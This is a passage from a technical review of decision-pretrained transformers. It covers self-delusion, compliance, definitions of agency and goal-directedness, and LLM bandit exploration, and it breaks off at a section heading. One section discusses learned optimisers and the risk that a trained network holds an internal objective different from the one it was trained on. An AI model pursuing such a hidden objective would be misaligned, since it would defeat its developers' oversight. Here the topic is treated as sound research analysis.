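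Training on the network's own actions could in principle make the weights go back and forth without settling, because each update changes the data for the next one. Wang and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. *OMGPT* (2025), which uses the same procedure, reports that the network's actions gradually moved closer to those of the ideal predictor.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. Suppose the expert in a recording opened box 1, and the learner chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2 or what the expert would have done next. Another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a task with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations would not solve this problem, which they describe as open. Lee and colleagues avoided it because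 they generated the tasks themselves and could compute the correct label for any record. The DPT's protection against self-delusion therefore depends on someone knowing the answer to every training task.

### Compliance

The condition that protects the DPT is compliance, the assumption behind Theorem 1 that recorded actions depend only on what had been observed. Under compliance, Lee and colleagues write the probability of a whole record $D$ under task $\tau$ as

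$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}(D;\tau)=\prod_{i}R_\tau(r_i\mid s_i,a_i)\;T_\tau(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\;\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}(a_i\mid s_i,D_{i-1}),$$

where $R_\tau$ gives the probability of each reward and $T_\tau$ that of each next state. The last factor is the same for every task, so only the rewards and the next states count as evidence, exactly as in the formula with $\text{do}(a)$. When the DPT later acts and the program adds its actions to the record, the ideal predictor handles them correctly because it never learned to treat any recorded action as informative.

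This is also why compliant ways of collecting data are interchangeable if they can produce the same records (Lee and colleagues' Proposition 6.4).

The result does not hold for DPT-Exp, a bandit model that Lee and colleagues trained on data that breaks compliance. They generated the data as they had for the original DPT, but always gave the extra pulls to the best arm instead of a random one. These extra pulls made up between 10% and 100% of the total, so on average 64% of all pulls went to the best arm and 9% to each of the others.

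Only someone who knows the best arm can collect data like this, so how often an arm appears in the record is evidence that it is good. After seeing one pull of arm 3 but not its reward, an ideal DPT-Exp would give that arm a 64% chance of being the best, while an ideal DPT would give it 20%.

DPT-Exp's answer is right if the record does come from such an expert. Lee and colleagues compared DPT-Exp with the original DPT offline, on records where the expert had made none, half or all of the pulls. DPT-Exp behaved like Lower Confidence Bound, the cautious rule that avoids arms with little data, and it excelled on these records. The original DPT still behaved like Thompson sampling.

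What DPT-Exp learned could hurt it online, where its own pulls are added to the record. Its training data has almost the same frequencies as the example from Ortega and colleagues, in which an imperfect expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time. If DPT-Exp started from an empty record, it could treat its own first random pulls as an expert's and return to those arms too often. The comparison with the original DPT does not test this because it was offline, so the model added nothing to the record.

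Compliance also requires the record to contain everything that the data collector used to choose its actions. A Thompson sampler's complete history meets this requirement, but the last 20 pulls of a long run do not, because they omit the earlier results behind the sampler's preference for one arm. Shuffling the history would cause the same problem, since a pull from late in the run could appear before the results that led to it. Lee and colleagues shuffled the records for the basic bandits, where the collector chose arms at fixed frequencies, but kept the Thompson sampler's records in order.

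Lee and colleagues' Dark Room experiment with PPO's records probably breaks the condition, because a record from a late episode would show the agent walking towards a goal it had found much earlier. They count PPO as a source that meets the condition, which is correct for its full history but not for a single late episode. This did the resulting DPT little harm, probably because a single step onto the goal square is stronger evidence of the goal's location than the agent's actions. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to have little effect when observations reveal most of the hidden facts.

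### Sticking to a guess

The version of the DPT in Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1, which also reads the earlier part of the current episode, deliberately treats some of its own actions as evidence. During training, the actions it reads there all come from the optimal policy for the task. The posterior that it learns is

$$P(\tau\mid D,\xi_h)\propto P(\tau\mid D)\prod_{i\le h}\pi^{*}_\tau(a_i\mid s_i),$$

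where $\xi_h$ is the list of states and actions so far in the episode. The product has the same role as the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ in prize-or-frog. When the model acts, the actions in the list are its own guesses, but it uses them as if they came from someone who knew the goal.

This error is useful because it makes the model stick to one guess for a whole episode, as posterior sampling does. When the episode ends, the program moves the states, actions and rewards into the dataset $D$ and clears the list. Actions in $D$ do not count as evidence, so the false certainty lasts at most one episode.

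A corridor problem shows what can happen without such consistency. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. A teacher who knows which end always walks straight there. The student can see only a few squares ahead, and it learns to predict the teacher's actions in situations reached by random movement. Its past steps therefore give no evidence of where the goal is, so it correctly gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each until it can see one end.

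The student has no delusion, but it wanders at random. If each end is 10 squares away and the student can see one square ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to get close enough to see an end, compared with nine if it picked a direction and kept going.

However, the version in Theorem 1 can keep acting on a wrong guess. In the earlier Dark Room example, the goal could be in the top left or bottom right corner, each nine steps from the start. The model walks to one of them. The list for the current episode doesn't record rewards, so if the goal is in the other corner, the model stays in the wrong one until the episode ends. It would earn about 46 on average. An agent that noticed the missing reward and walked to the other corner would average about 82.

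### Learning from weak players

A model can also go wrong even when nothing about the environment is hidden, if its training data contains more bad players than good ones. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this problem predictor-policy incoherence. They study models that learn to predict complete games, including the result. A program gets such a model to play by putting "win" at the start of its input, so that the model predicts the moves of a player who goes on to win.

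Their simplest example is a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they play in the other two rounds. All other sequences lose.

Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all games are wins that started with a diamond. Another half start with a heart and win half the time, which makes 1/4 of all games. The probability of a diamond as the first card, given a win, is therefore

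$$\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/4}=\frac13,$$

and the probability of a heart is 2/3. The model is right about the players it learned from. But its own later choices would be much better than theirs, because after a first diamond it always plays two more. It avoids the diamond because random players usually waste it, and it wins only 2/3 of its games although it could win all of them.

Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own games. After the first round of retraining, the data comes from a player who always finishes a sequence of diamonds correctly. The probability of starting with a diamond, given a win, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and then to 2/3 and 4/5 in the next two rounds. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem of this type, as long as the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

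Two experiments also tested retraining. The first used a padlock with 15 switches, each of which had to be in the right position. Ten of the correct positions were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The training data came from players who knew the whole code, so the lock opened whenever a player finished setting the last few switches. The model learned to expect that its own guesses would open the lock too.

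Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability of the lock opening and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two match. After the first training it was 1.386, the value for a model that is certain of an event whose true probability is one in four. After retraining on the model's own attempts and their real results, the divergence fell to 0.177.

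The model became far less overconfident, but its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model with the same total amount of training, all on random moves, succeeded in only 0.05% of games. Most of the skill therefore came from the expert data, and retraining mainly corrected the model's predictions about its own actions.

The second experiment used noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The table shows the scores of the model when the program asked it for a win:

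| | Playing first | Playing second | Incoherence, playing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 |

The model clearly played better after retraining, but it is less clear that greater coherence was the reason. The last column measures how much the model's moves change when the program requests a win, and it was slightly higher after two rounds than before retraining. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory predicts more coherence only in the limit. Practice on games with better moves could also explain the higher scores.

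A DPT avoids the original form of this problem. In the card game, the optimal policy starts with a diamond, so every label for the first round would be a diamond. The random players' later mistakes would appear only in the records, which the DPT does not learn to imitate.

### Two doors

Labels from an informed expert can cause the opposite mistake, where the model acts as if its later choices will be better than they turn out to be. The following example is a calculation from the DPT recipe, not an experimental result.

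At the start of each episode, the agent can go left or right. Going right gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Going left leads to two doors, one with a reward of +1 and the other with −10. The order of the doors differs between tasks but is fixed within each one, and the agent starts each task without information about the order.

The optimal policy for any particular task is to go left and open the good door, because 1 is more than 0.5. The label for the starting position is therefore "left" in every task, and an ideal DPT goes left with certainty. At the doors, half of the labels are for the first door and half for the second, so the DPT picks one at random. Its average reward in the first episode is

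$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-10)=-4.5.$$

Going right would have earned 0.5. The DPT's predictions are all correct, since the two doors are equally likely and an informed expert would go left. But going left is a good choice only for an agent that will know which door to open, and the DPT will not have that information when it reaches the doors.

The result of the first episode reveals the order of the doors. From then on the DPT earns 1 per episode, and after enough episodes it makes up for the loss:

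| Number of episodes | Ideal DPT, average total | Always going right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

With 20 episodes, going left first is the best plan, but the DPT would also go left first with only one. If the penalty for the bad door were 1,000 instead of 10, the DPT would lose 499.5 on average in the first episode and need 1,001 episodes to draw level. If a mistake ended the task permanently, the DPT would have no later episodes to make up the loss.

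The proven limits on the DPT's regret don't rule this out. Lee and colleagues' result for problems with states assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1. It limits how fast losses grow over many episodes but doesn't guarantee an acceptable first episode.

Game-playing researchers call a similar error strategy fusion. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) describes it in programs that handle hidden information by guessing the full state of the game many times and solving each guess separately. Each solution uses a different strategy, although the player could not tell the situations apart. In one example, based on rock, paper, scissors, the first player can leave the game and lose 0.6 or stay and play. The program calculates as if the opponent could see the first player's choice, so it expects to lose 1 by staying and leaves. The opponent actually has to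 guess, so staying loses nothing on average. The program is too cautious because the imaginary knowledge belongs to the opponent, whereas in the two-door problem it belongs to the agent itself and makes the DPT too bold.

Several examples from imitation learning resemble the two doors. In one from Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can only learn by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. With four doors in total, a student that imitates the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a tiger behind one door and gold behind the other. The agent could first listen for the tiger, for a small penalty. The expert never listens because it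 already knows where the tiger is, so the imitator opens a door at random, with an average return of −45 before discounting.

These failures arise within a single episode. If the task repeats, a DPT has an advantage because it can learn from the first result. The failures therefore matter much less in bandits and Dark Room, where a bad choice does little harm and the next attempt comes soon.

Training on the DPT's own actions would not solve the two-door problem. The records would contain many episodes in which the agent opened the bad door, but the label for the starting position would still be "left". Douglas and colleagues' retraining differs because their model learns from the results of its own games, while a DPT uses results only as evidence of what an informed expert would do.

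Weihs and colleagues' solution is to combine imitation with training on reward. Their method, ADVISOR, gives more weight to imitation where the student can predict the teacher's action, and more weight to reward where it can't. ADVISOR did better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone on a range of tasks. But it would probably still fail in the two-door problem if each episode were a new task. The student can predict the teacher's first move perfectly, so ADVISOR would train it to imitate that move and go left. ADVISOR would give more weight to reward only at the doors, where the teacher becomes unpredictable, and by then the student can no longer take the safe option.

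A more direct solution is to use labels from an expert with no more information than the agent. For a single episode, such an expert would go right. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor problem, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view of the environment was closer to their own. But this expert has to decide what to do under uncertainty, which is the problem the DPT's labels were meant to avoid.

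## Does the model meet existing definitions of an agent?

The running DPT system meets several published definitions of an agent, but the network on its own meets fewer. The system is an agent, at least to some degree, under most definitions based on behaviour. A stricter definition requires the network to search internally for actions that score well on an objective. There is little evidence about whether DPTs do this, and the evidence so far from a similar network suggests they don't.

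### Predicting a system from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes two strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its actions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) quote both descriptions and build a formal test on them.

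Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go. "It wants to win" is a short and useful description, while a list of the network's weights would be very long. Orseau and colleagues point out that this is true even when the network plays without look-ahead search and only reacts to the board.

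The DPT resembles AlphaGo's network in this respect. About 50,000 weights determine each of its choices, but we can predict most of a run by assuming that it is looking for the best arm. By Dennett's standard, that is enough to treat it as an agent.

The description sometimes fails, though. Someone who assumed that the DPT wanted reward and reasoned well about how to get it would expect it to pull the revealing arm, which an ideal DPT never does. It is more accurate to say that, in a bandit, the ideal DPT pulls each arm with a probability equal to the chance that the arm is the best. This rule is also short and mentions no beliefs or desires, so in bandits the DPT is closer to the thermostat than AlphaGo's network is.

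Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. If a system is equally likely to be either before anyone observes it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is what the system observed and $y$ is what it did. $M_g$ is the probability of those actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

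Their formulas can be applied to Dark Room, though the following is a calculation and not an experimental result. Suppose the DPT already has a record of a goal four squares up and five to the right of its starting corner. It walks up, then right, and stays there for the remaining 91 steps. Let the possible agents aim for any of the 100 squares, and let the possible devices choose each action from their position alone. The agents give this walk a probability of

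$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{2^4}\times\frac{1}{101}\approx 6\times10^{-6}.$$

The factor of 1/100 is for the choice of goal. The four factors of 1/2 are for the four steps where moving right was as good as moving up, and the 1/101 allows for the agent's unknown error rate. The devices give the walk a probability of about $1.6\times10^{-13}$, because nothing links the action on one square to the action on the next. The odds are therefore about 38 million to one in favour of an agent.

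Those odds depend on which devices the observer considers. A script that always walked to this square and stopped would produce the same walk, and therefore the same odds, even though it could not reach any other goal.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit qualifies, because it would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

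This definition excludes most policies trained by reinforcement learning once their weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues do count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats similarly. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

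The DPT's weights are frozen too, but its behaviour still adapts. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the controls in Dark Room, the system inferred from its record what each action did and acted accordingly. An offline DPT would not adapt to a later change, because its record would be fixed.

Kenton and colleagues use an example that closely resembles the DPT's online loop. A mouse repeatedly enters a small grid and learns from earlier episodes which way to go for cheese. Its memory of those episodes has the same role as the DPT's record. The experimenter changes where the cheese tends to be, lets the mouse learn, and checks whether its settled behaviour has changed.

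Their test also identifies what a system is adapting for. In a bandit, the payout counts as the objective if the policy meets two conditions. It must respond to a change in how the arms pay out, even if the payouts have no further effects, and it must stop responding if the choice of arm no longer affects the payout. An ideal DPT trained on interchangeable arms meets both conditions. It settles on whichever arm is best. If all arms paid the same, it would choose each equally often on average over many runs, whether that payout was high or low.

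But the DPT adapts reliably only to the kinds of change its training covered. In the linear bandits, for example, it would probably keep drawing the same conclusions if the relationship between the ten arms changed. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their test correctly identifies agents also assumes that agents act optimally after every change, which even an ideal DPT does not always do.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. The test requires distinguishing ordinary variables from "mechanisms", which determine how one variable depends on others. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same causal model may or may not contain an agent, depending on how someone draws it.

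The DPT illustrates this problem. It adapts if its record counts as part of the policy, because the policy then changes as results come in. But if the record counts as an ordinary input, the policy is a fixed function from records to actions.

Treating the record as an ordinary input because the DPT applies a fixed rule to it would also disqualify the training processes that Kenton and colleagues count as agents. A computer running the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO also follows a fixed program that turns its past observations and rewards into actions. It stores what it has learned in weights instead of a list, but the rule for updating those weights stays the same. A better test is whether stored experience changes what the system does, and in the DPT's online loop it does.

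### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The observer doesn't have to assume that the system is good at reaching the goal. For each level of success, the observer considers the most random policy that achieves it. The score for a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$ is

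$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{m}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi^{m}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies $\pi^m$ that the observer considers. For a single choice, each policy gives option $d$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]}$. At $\beta=0$ all options are equally likely, a large positive $\beta$ makes the best option almost certain, and a negative $\beta$ favours worse options.

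Take a bandit with five arms. If the system chooses at random, no goal predicts its choices better than chance, so it scores 0. If it always chooses the best arm, a very large $\beta$ predicts every choice with near certainty, and the score is

$$\ln 1-\ln\tfrac15=\ln 5\approx 1.61.$$

To get scores between these two, suppose that the other four arms pay equally badly and the system divides its remaining choices evenly among them:

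| Probability of choosing the best arm | MEG for payout |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.61 |

An ideal DPT starts with a probability of 0.2 for each arm, so its first choice scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, so a 0 means that the random first choice provides no evidence, not that the DPT has no goal. As the record grows and the DPT settles on the best arm, its score per choice approaches 1.61.

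The score also depends on the sampling rule. If the network gives the best arm a probability of 0.6, a program that samples from its output scores 0.38, while one that takes the most probable arm scores 1.61 with the same weights and record. Exploration lowers the score while it lasts, even if it leads to more reward later.

A DPT trained on worst-arm labels could score just as high. If all five arms give different rewards, always choosing the worst one also scores $\ln 5$, because this is as unlikely to happen by chance as always choosing the best one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

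A system can also score high on MEG by accident. A machine that is stuck on arm 3 scores 1.61 in a task where arm 3 is the best, but 0 when averaged over tasks where each arm is equally likely to be the best. A DPT with enough data would still score close to 1.61, so testing on many tasks gives much better evidence than testing on one.

Easier goals provide less evidence. If two of the five arms are equally good and better than the rest, always choosing one of them scores only $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal area in a small grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 with a goal area of one square to 16.8 with three squares, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

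*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a critique of both behavioural and internal measures, reports conceptual and technical problems with MEG and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the chosen variables. Given enough possible utility functions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions. The scores for the five-armed bandit are informative only because the experimenters chose payouts as the thing to measure.

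### The network and the loop

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility its choices can't affect. During training, the DPT's predictions don't cause any arm to be pulled, so the DPT scores 0 for payout, however accurate its predictions are. The same weights can score up to 1.61 per choice once a program pulls the predicted arms.

The record is just as important. If the program never added results to it, the ideal network would receive an empty record in every round and keep choosing at random. In Lee and colleagues' basic bandit, random choice would have an average regret of 1/3 per pull, or about 167 over 500 pulls. That is more than 14 times the regret that Sasnauskas and colleagues measured for a working DPT.

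The program is simple and contains no information about how to interpret the results it stores. If the network ignored the record, the system would learn nothing. The ability to learn from results is therefore in the network's weights, but the system can use it only if the program supplies those results. If anything here is an adaptive agent, it is the network together with the program and the record.

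Whether the DPT's network and program count separately depends on how much detail the causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how much reward they will bring. Under their test, the system counts as two agents if the causal model includes the signals between the parts, and one if it leaves them out. Similarly, the network and program would count as a single decision-maker in a model containing only the DPT's pulls and payouts.

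The offline DPT is an intermediate case because it behaves in a goal-directed way but can't learn anything new about the task. If its record shows where the goal is in Dark Room, it can walk there from any square, responding to its position at every step. But the record doesn't grow, so the DPT would keep walking to the same place if the goal moved.

A definition could also require an agent to learn from reward, as reinforcement learning systems do. The DPT's training would not meet that requirement. After training, the DPT uses rewards only as evidence about which action would be labelled optimal. It would therefore meet a definition that requires only learning from the results of its actions, but not one that requires reward to reinforce behaviour.

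### Is there an optimiser inside the network?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings. A system is an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The paper calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

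Good behaviour is not enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. Similarly, a DPT could have learned to calculate good predictions from records without comparing possible actions against an objective.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system appears to pursue from the one it uses in an internal search. An ordinary DPT appears to pursue reward, but it might have no internal objective. Reversing the rewards could help show which rule its behaviour follows, but not whether the network carries out a search.

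In simple bandits, it is hard to say what would count as a search. Thompson sampling draws a value for each action and picks the action with the highest one, which is a search over a few options. But a network can produce the same action probabilities without drawing or comparing values.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that research on networks such as RL², which learn from reward how to adapt to new tasks, came closest to producing learned optimisers. The DPT trains on labels instead of reward but adapts in a similar way, so it is a natural place to look for a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

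### What one small network computes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used the DPT recipe to train a three-layer transformer on navigation tasks, then studied how it chose its actions. Some tasks used an open 5-by-5 grid and others used branching mazes, with 127 positions in the test maze. The network received a code of ten random numbers for each position. The codes were new in every test task, so the network had to work out how the positions were connected from its record of exploration.

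The network adapted quickly. In the grid, it usually performed near the maximum if its record included the reward just once. It did much better than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, did from the same records. In over 60% of test runs it took a shortcut that was not in its record, compared with 2% for random choices.

This behavior looks like planning. Fang and Rajan tested two standard explanations for it. One is that the network estimates the value of its position, meaning the expected future reward from there. The other is that it computes a path through the positions between it and the goal.

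Linear decoders trained on the network's internal activity recovered values well in the grid, but the decoded values fitted straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed. In the maze, the decoders were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the network from distant positions.

Fang and Rajan also found no sign of path planning at the moment of decision. A network that planned a route would need information about the positions along it. This network's choices depended mainly on the parts of its record near its current position or the goal. When they blocked its access to the positions in between, it still chose correctly.

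They propose that in the grid, the network uses its record to build a map, calculates the angle from its position to the goal, and moves in that direction. By the second layer, the decoders could recover the position and angle accurately. Removing access to records near the current position or the goal also harmed performance most in that layer. The map formed almost as well without any reward in the record, so it seems to represent the room itself and not only the way to the goal.

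The network uses a different method for the maze. The correct move is into a left or right branch at only six of the 127 positions, all of them on the path from the maze's entrance to the reward. The network appears to mark the recorded steps on that path. If one of the marked steps involves its current position, the network uses that step to choose a branch. Otherwise it usually moves back towards the entrance.

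Fang and Rajan conclude that the network mostly retrieves results it has already calculated and stored alongside its record. This is evidence against the network being a learned optimiser that compares plans each time it acts. But the earlier calculations in the maze might be a kind of planning, because the marks seem to spread outwards from the reward. However, only one direct path leads from the entrance to the reward, so the network doesn't need to compare alternatives to find it.

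The results show what the network doesn't need more convincingly than they show exactly how it works. Linear decoders can find information that the network never uses and miss information stored in a more complicated form. Blocking access to parts of the record is a more direct test. The network still succeeds without the intermediate positions, which is good evidence against step-by-step planning at the moment of decision.

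Other DPTs may work differently. Following the angle to the goal is enough in an open grid, but it would fail if walls blocked the way. Fang and Rajan also gave the network its record before its current position, while Lee and colleagues put the current position first, so their network can take its position into account while it processes the record.

All these tests were offline, so they don't show how a network represents uncertainty or explores when its record is empty. Fang and Rajan's main analysis also covers only the best of five trained networks, though changes such as adding layers did not meaningfully affect the results. Their findings still show why behaviour is weak evidence of search. Earlier research had inferred planning from the behaviour of similar systems, but this network also found new shortcuts, apparently without planning them step by step.

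### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Network with a fixed record | Network with its online loop |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, if the record shows the goal | Yes, though a short mechanical rule also works in bandits |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Probably, in the Dark Room example | Probably, once it has found the goal |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No, because the record can't change | Yes, for changes like those in training |
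| MEG for payout, with five arms (MacDermott and colleagues) | Between 0 and 1.61, depending on the record | Starts at 0 and approaches 1.61 per choice |
| Learned optimiser (Hubinger and colleagues) | Unknown, with some evidence against | Unknown, because the loop adds no search |

The definitions disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Kenton and colleagues want to know which systems will adjust their behaviour to keep influencing an outcome. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned that a network may have an internal objective that differs from the one it was trained on. A system can adjust its behaviour without any internal search, so evidence that it adapts is not evidence that it is a learned optimiser.

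Calling the DPT an agent also doesn't imply that its agency is like a person's. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for humans. The definition requires neither experience nor an understanding of what a goal is.

Calling every trained network an agent by default is also risky, because the word can suggest an internal goal that nobody has found. Hubinger and colleagues use the more neutral term "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, whether or not it is an optimiser. That term fits the DPT's network, while "agent" in Kenton and colleagues' sense fits the network running in its online loop.

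## Do language models pretrained on text also explore and adapt toward reward?

Language models can adapt to rewards in their input, and some explore simple problems well. But nearly all the experiments described here used models with further training, so they are weak evidence about base models, which learn only to predict text. Developers usually add this further training, called post-training, after text prediction. Two common forms are reinforcement learning and instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict text, but on chosen examples of good responses.

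### How text differs from decision pretraining

A base model's loss has the same form as the DPT's, so an ideal base model also gives each continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs. The difference is in the targets. Let $w$ be the kind of person writing and $\tau$ the situation, including anything the writer knows but the text doesn't show. The ideal probability of the next word $x$ is

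$$P(x\mid \text{text})=\sum_{w,\tau}P(w,\tau\mid\text{text})\,\pi_w(x\mid\text{text},\tau),$$

where $\pi_w$ describes what that kind of writer would put next. In decision pretraining, the only "writer" is an expert who knows the task and names the best action. On the internet, most words don't mark a decision at all, and those that do mark what somebody did, which may not have been the best choice.

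Text also rarely includes rewards. A DPT's training examples attach a reward to every action, so the network can learn how results should change the next choice. Recipes and news stories rarely include how well each step worked. Some text does include this, such as game records, laboratory notes and forum threads about fixing a computer, but the writers don't use a common scale.

Writers, too, often know things that their text doesn't state. A chess commentator may already know who won, and a doctor's notes may leave out what the doctor saw. When a model trained on such text acts, it can fall into self-delusion, treating its own guesses as if an informed writer had made them.

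Finally, writers vary in competence. Suppose a log of presses on five buttons makes it clear that button 3 gives the most reward. Half of the people who write such logs always press the best button from then on, and the other half press at random. A perfect predictor gives button 3 a probability of $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$. If the program samples a different button, only a random presser could have written that entry, so the predictor then gives every button an equal probability. Half of all runs would end up pressing at random. A program that always took the most probable action would press button 3 every time.

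The scarcity of optimal-action labels and recorded rewards in text probably matters most. The DPT gets its goal from the labels, and a model has little to learn adaptation from unless its data records how actions turned out. The writers' mixed competence matters less, because the prompt or the sampling rule can favour the better ones. Their private knowledge matters mainly once the model's own actions enter its input.

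But text, unlike the DPT's labels, also includes people describing experiments, changing their minds and explaining why. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn to experiment from demonstrations and explanations. So neither the DPT's success nor the differences in training settle whether a text predictor would explore.

### The first bandit tests

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in words. All three were chat models rather than base models. In the main problem, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The model chose an arm in each of 100 rounds, with the instructions and the results so far in its prompt.

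The experimenters varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs:

- The arms were either buttons or advertisements.
- The instructions either hinted at the need to explore or were neutral.
- The results appeared either as a full list or as a summary with each arm's average.
- The model named either one arm or a probability for each.
- The model either answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

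They also varied the temperature, which controls randomness. At temperature 0 the model always produces its most probable next word, and at temperature 1 it samples the next word from its probabilities.

Only one configuration explored satisfactorily, which was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with buttons, the hint, the summary and a repeated reminder to reason first. Most of the others had what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call suffix failures, where the model never chooses the best arm again after some early point. A few spread their choices almost evenly and never settled on one arm. The table compares some GPT-4 configurations with standard algorithms. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that every arm was chosen equally often.

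| Method | Runs without the best arm in the last 50 rounds | Least-used arm's share, times five |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Always the best average so far | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, gives probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 |

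Each GPT-4 result comes from only ten runs, but longer tests support the main findings. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in over 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds. With the successful prompt, it had them in only 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds, but that rose to 12% when the same prompt gave a full list of results. GPT-4 could therefore explore, but it did so reliably only when another program had summarised the results.

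The reward figures are less clear. Over those 200 rounds, the successful configuration and Thompson sampling both had slightly lower median rewards than the greedy algorithm, which chooses the option with the best average reward so far. When just under half of the runs get stuck, the median doesn't show the reward they lose, and 200 rounds are too few for those losses to dominate the total. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore relied on failure rates instead of reward.

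An online DPT explores because the program samples from calibrated probabilities, but sampling barely helped GPT-4 with the basic prompt. When GPT-4 stated its own probabilities, they stayed too close to uniform. The successful configuration had no randomness, so its exploration had to come from the written reasoning and the changing summary.

### Larger tests and training on an explorer's choices

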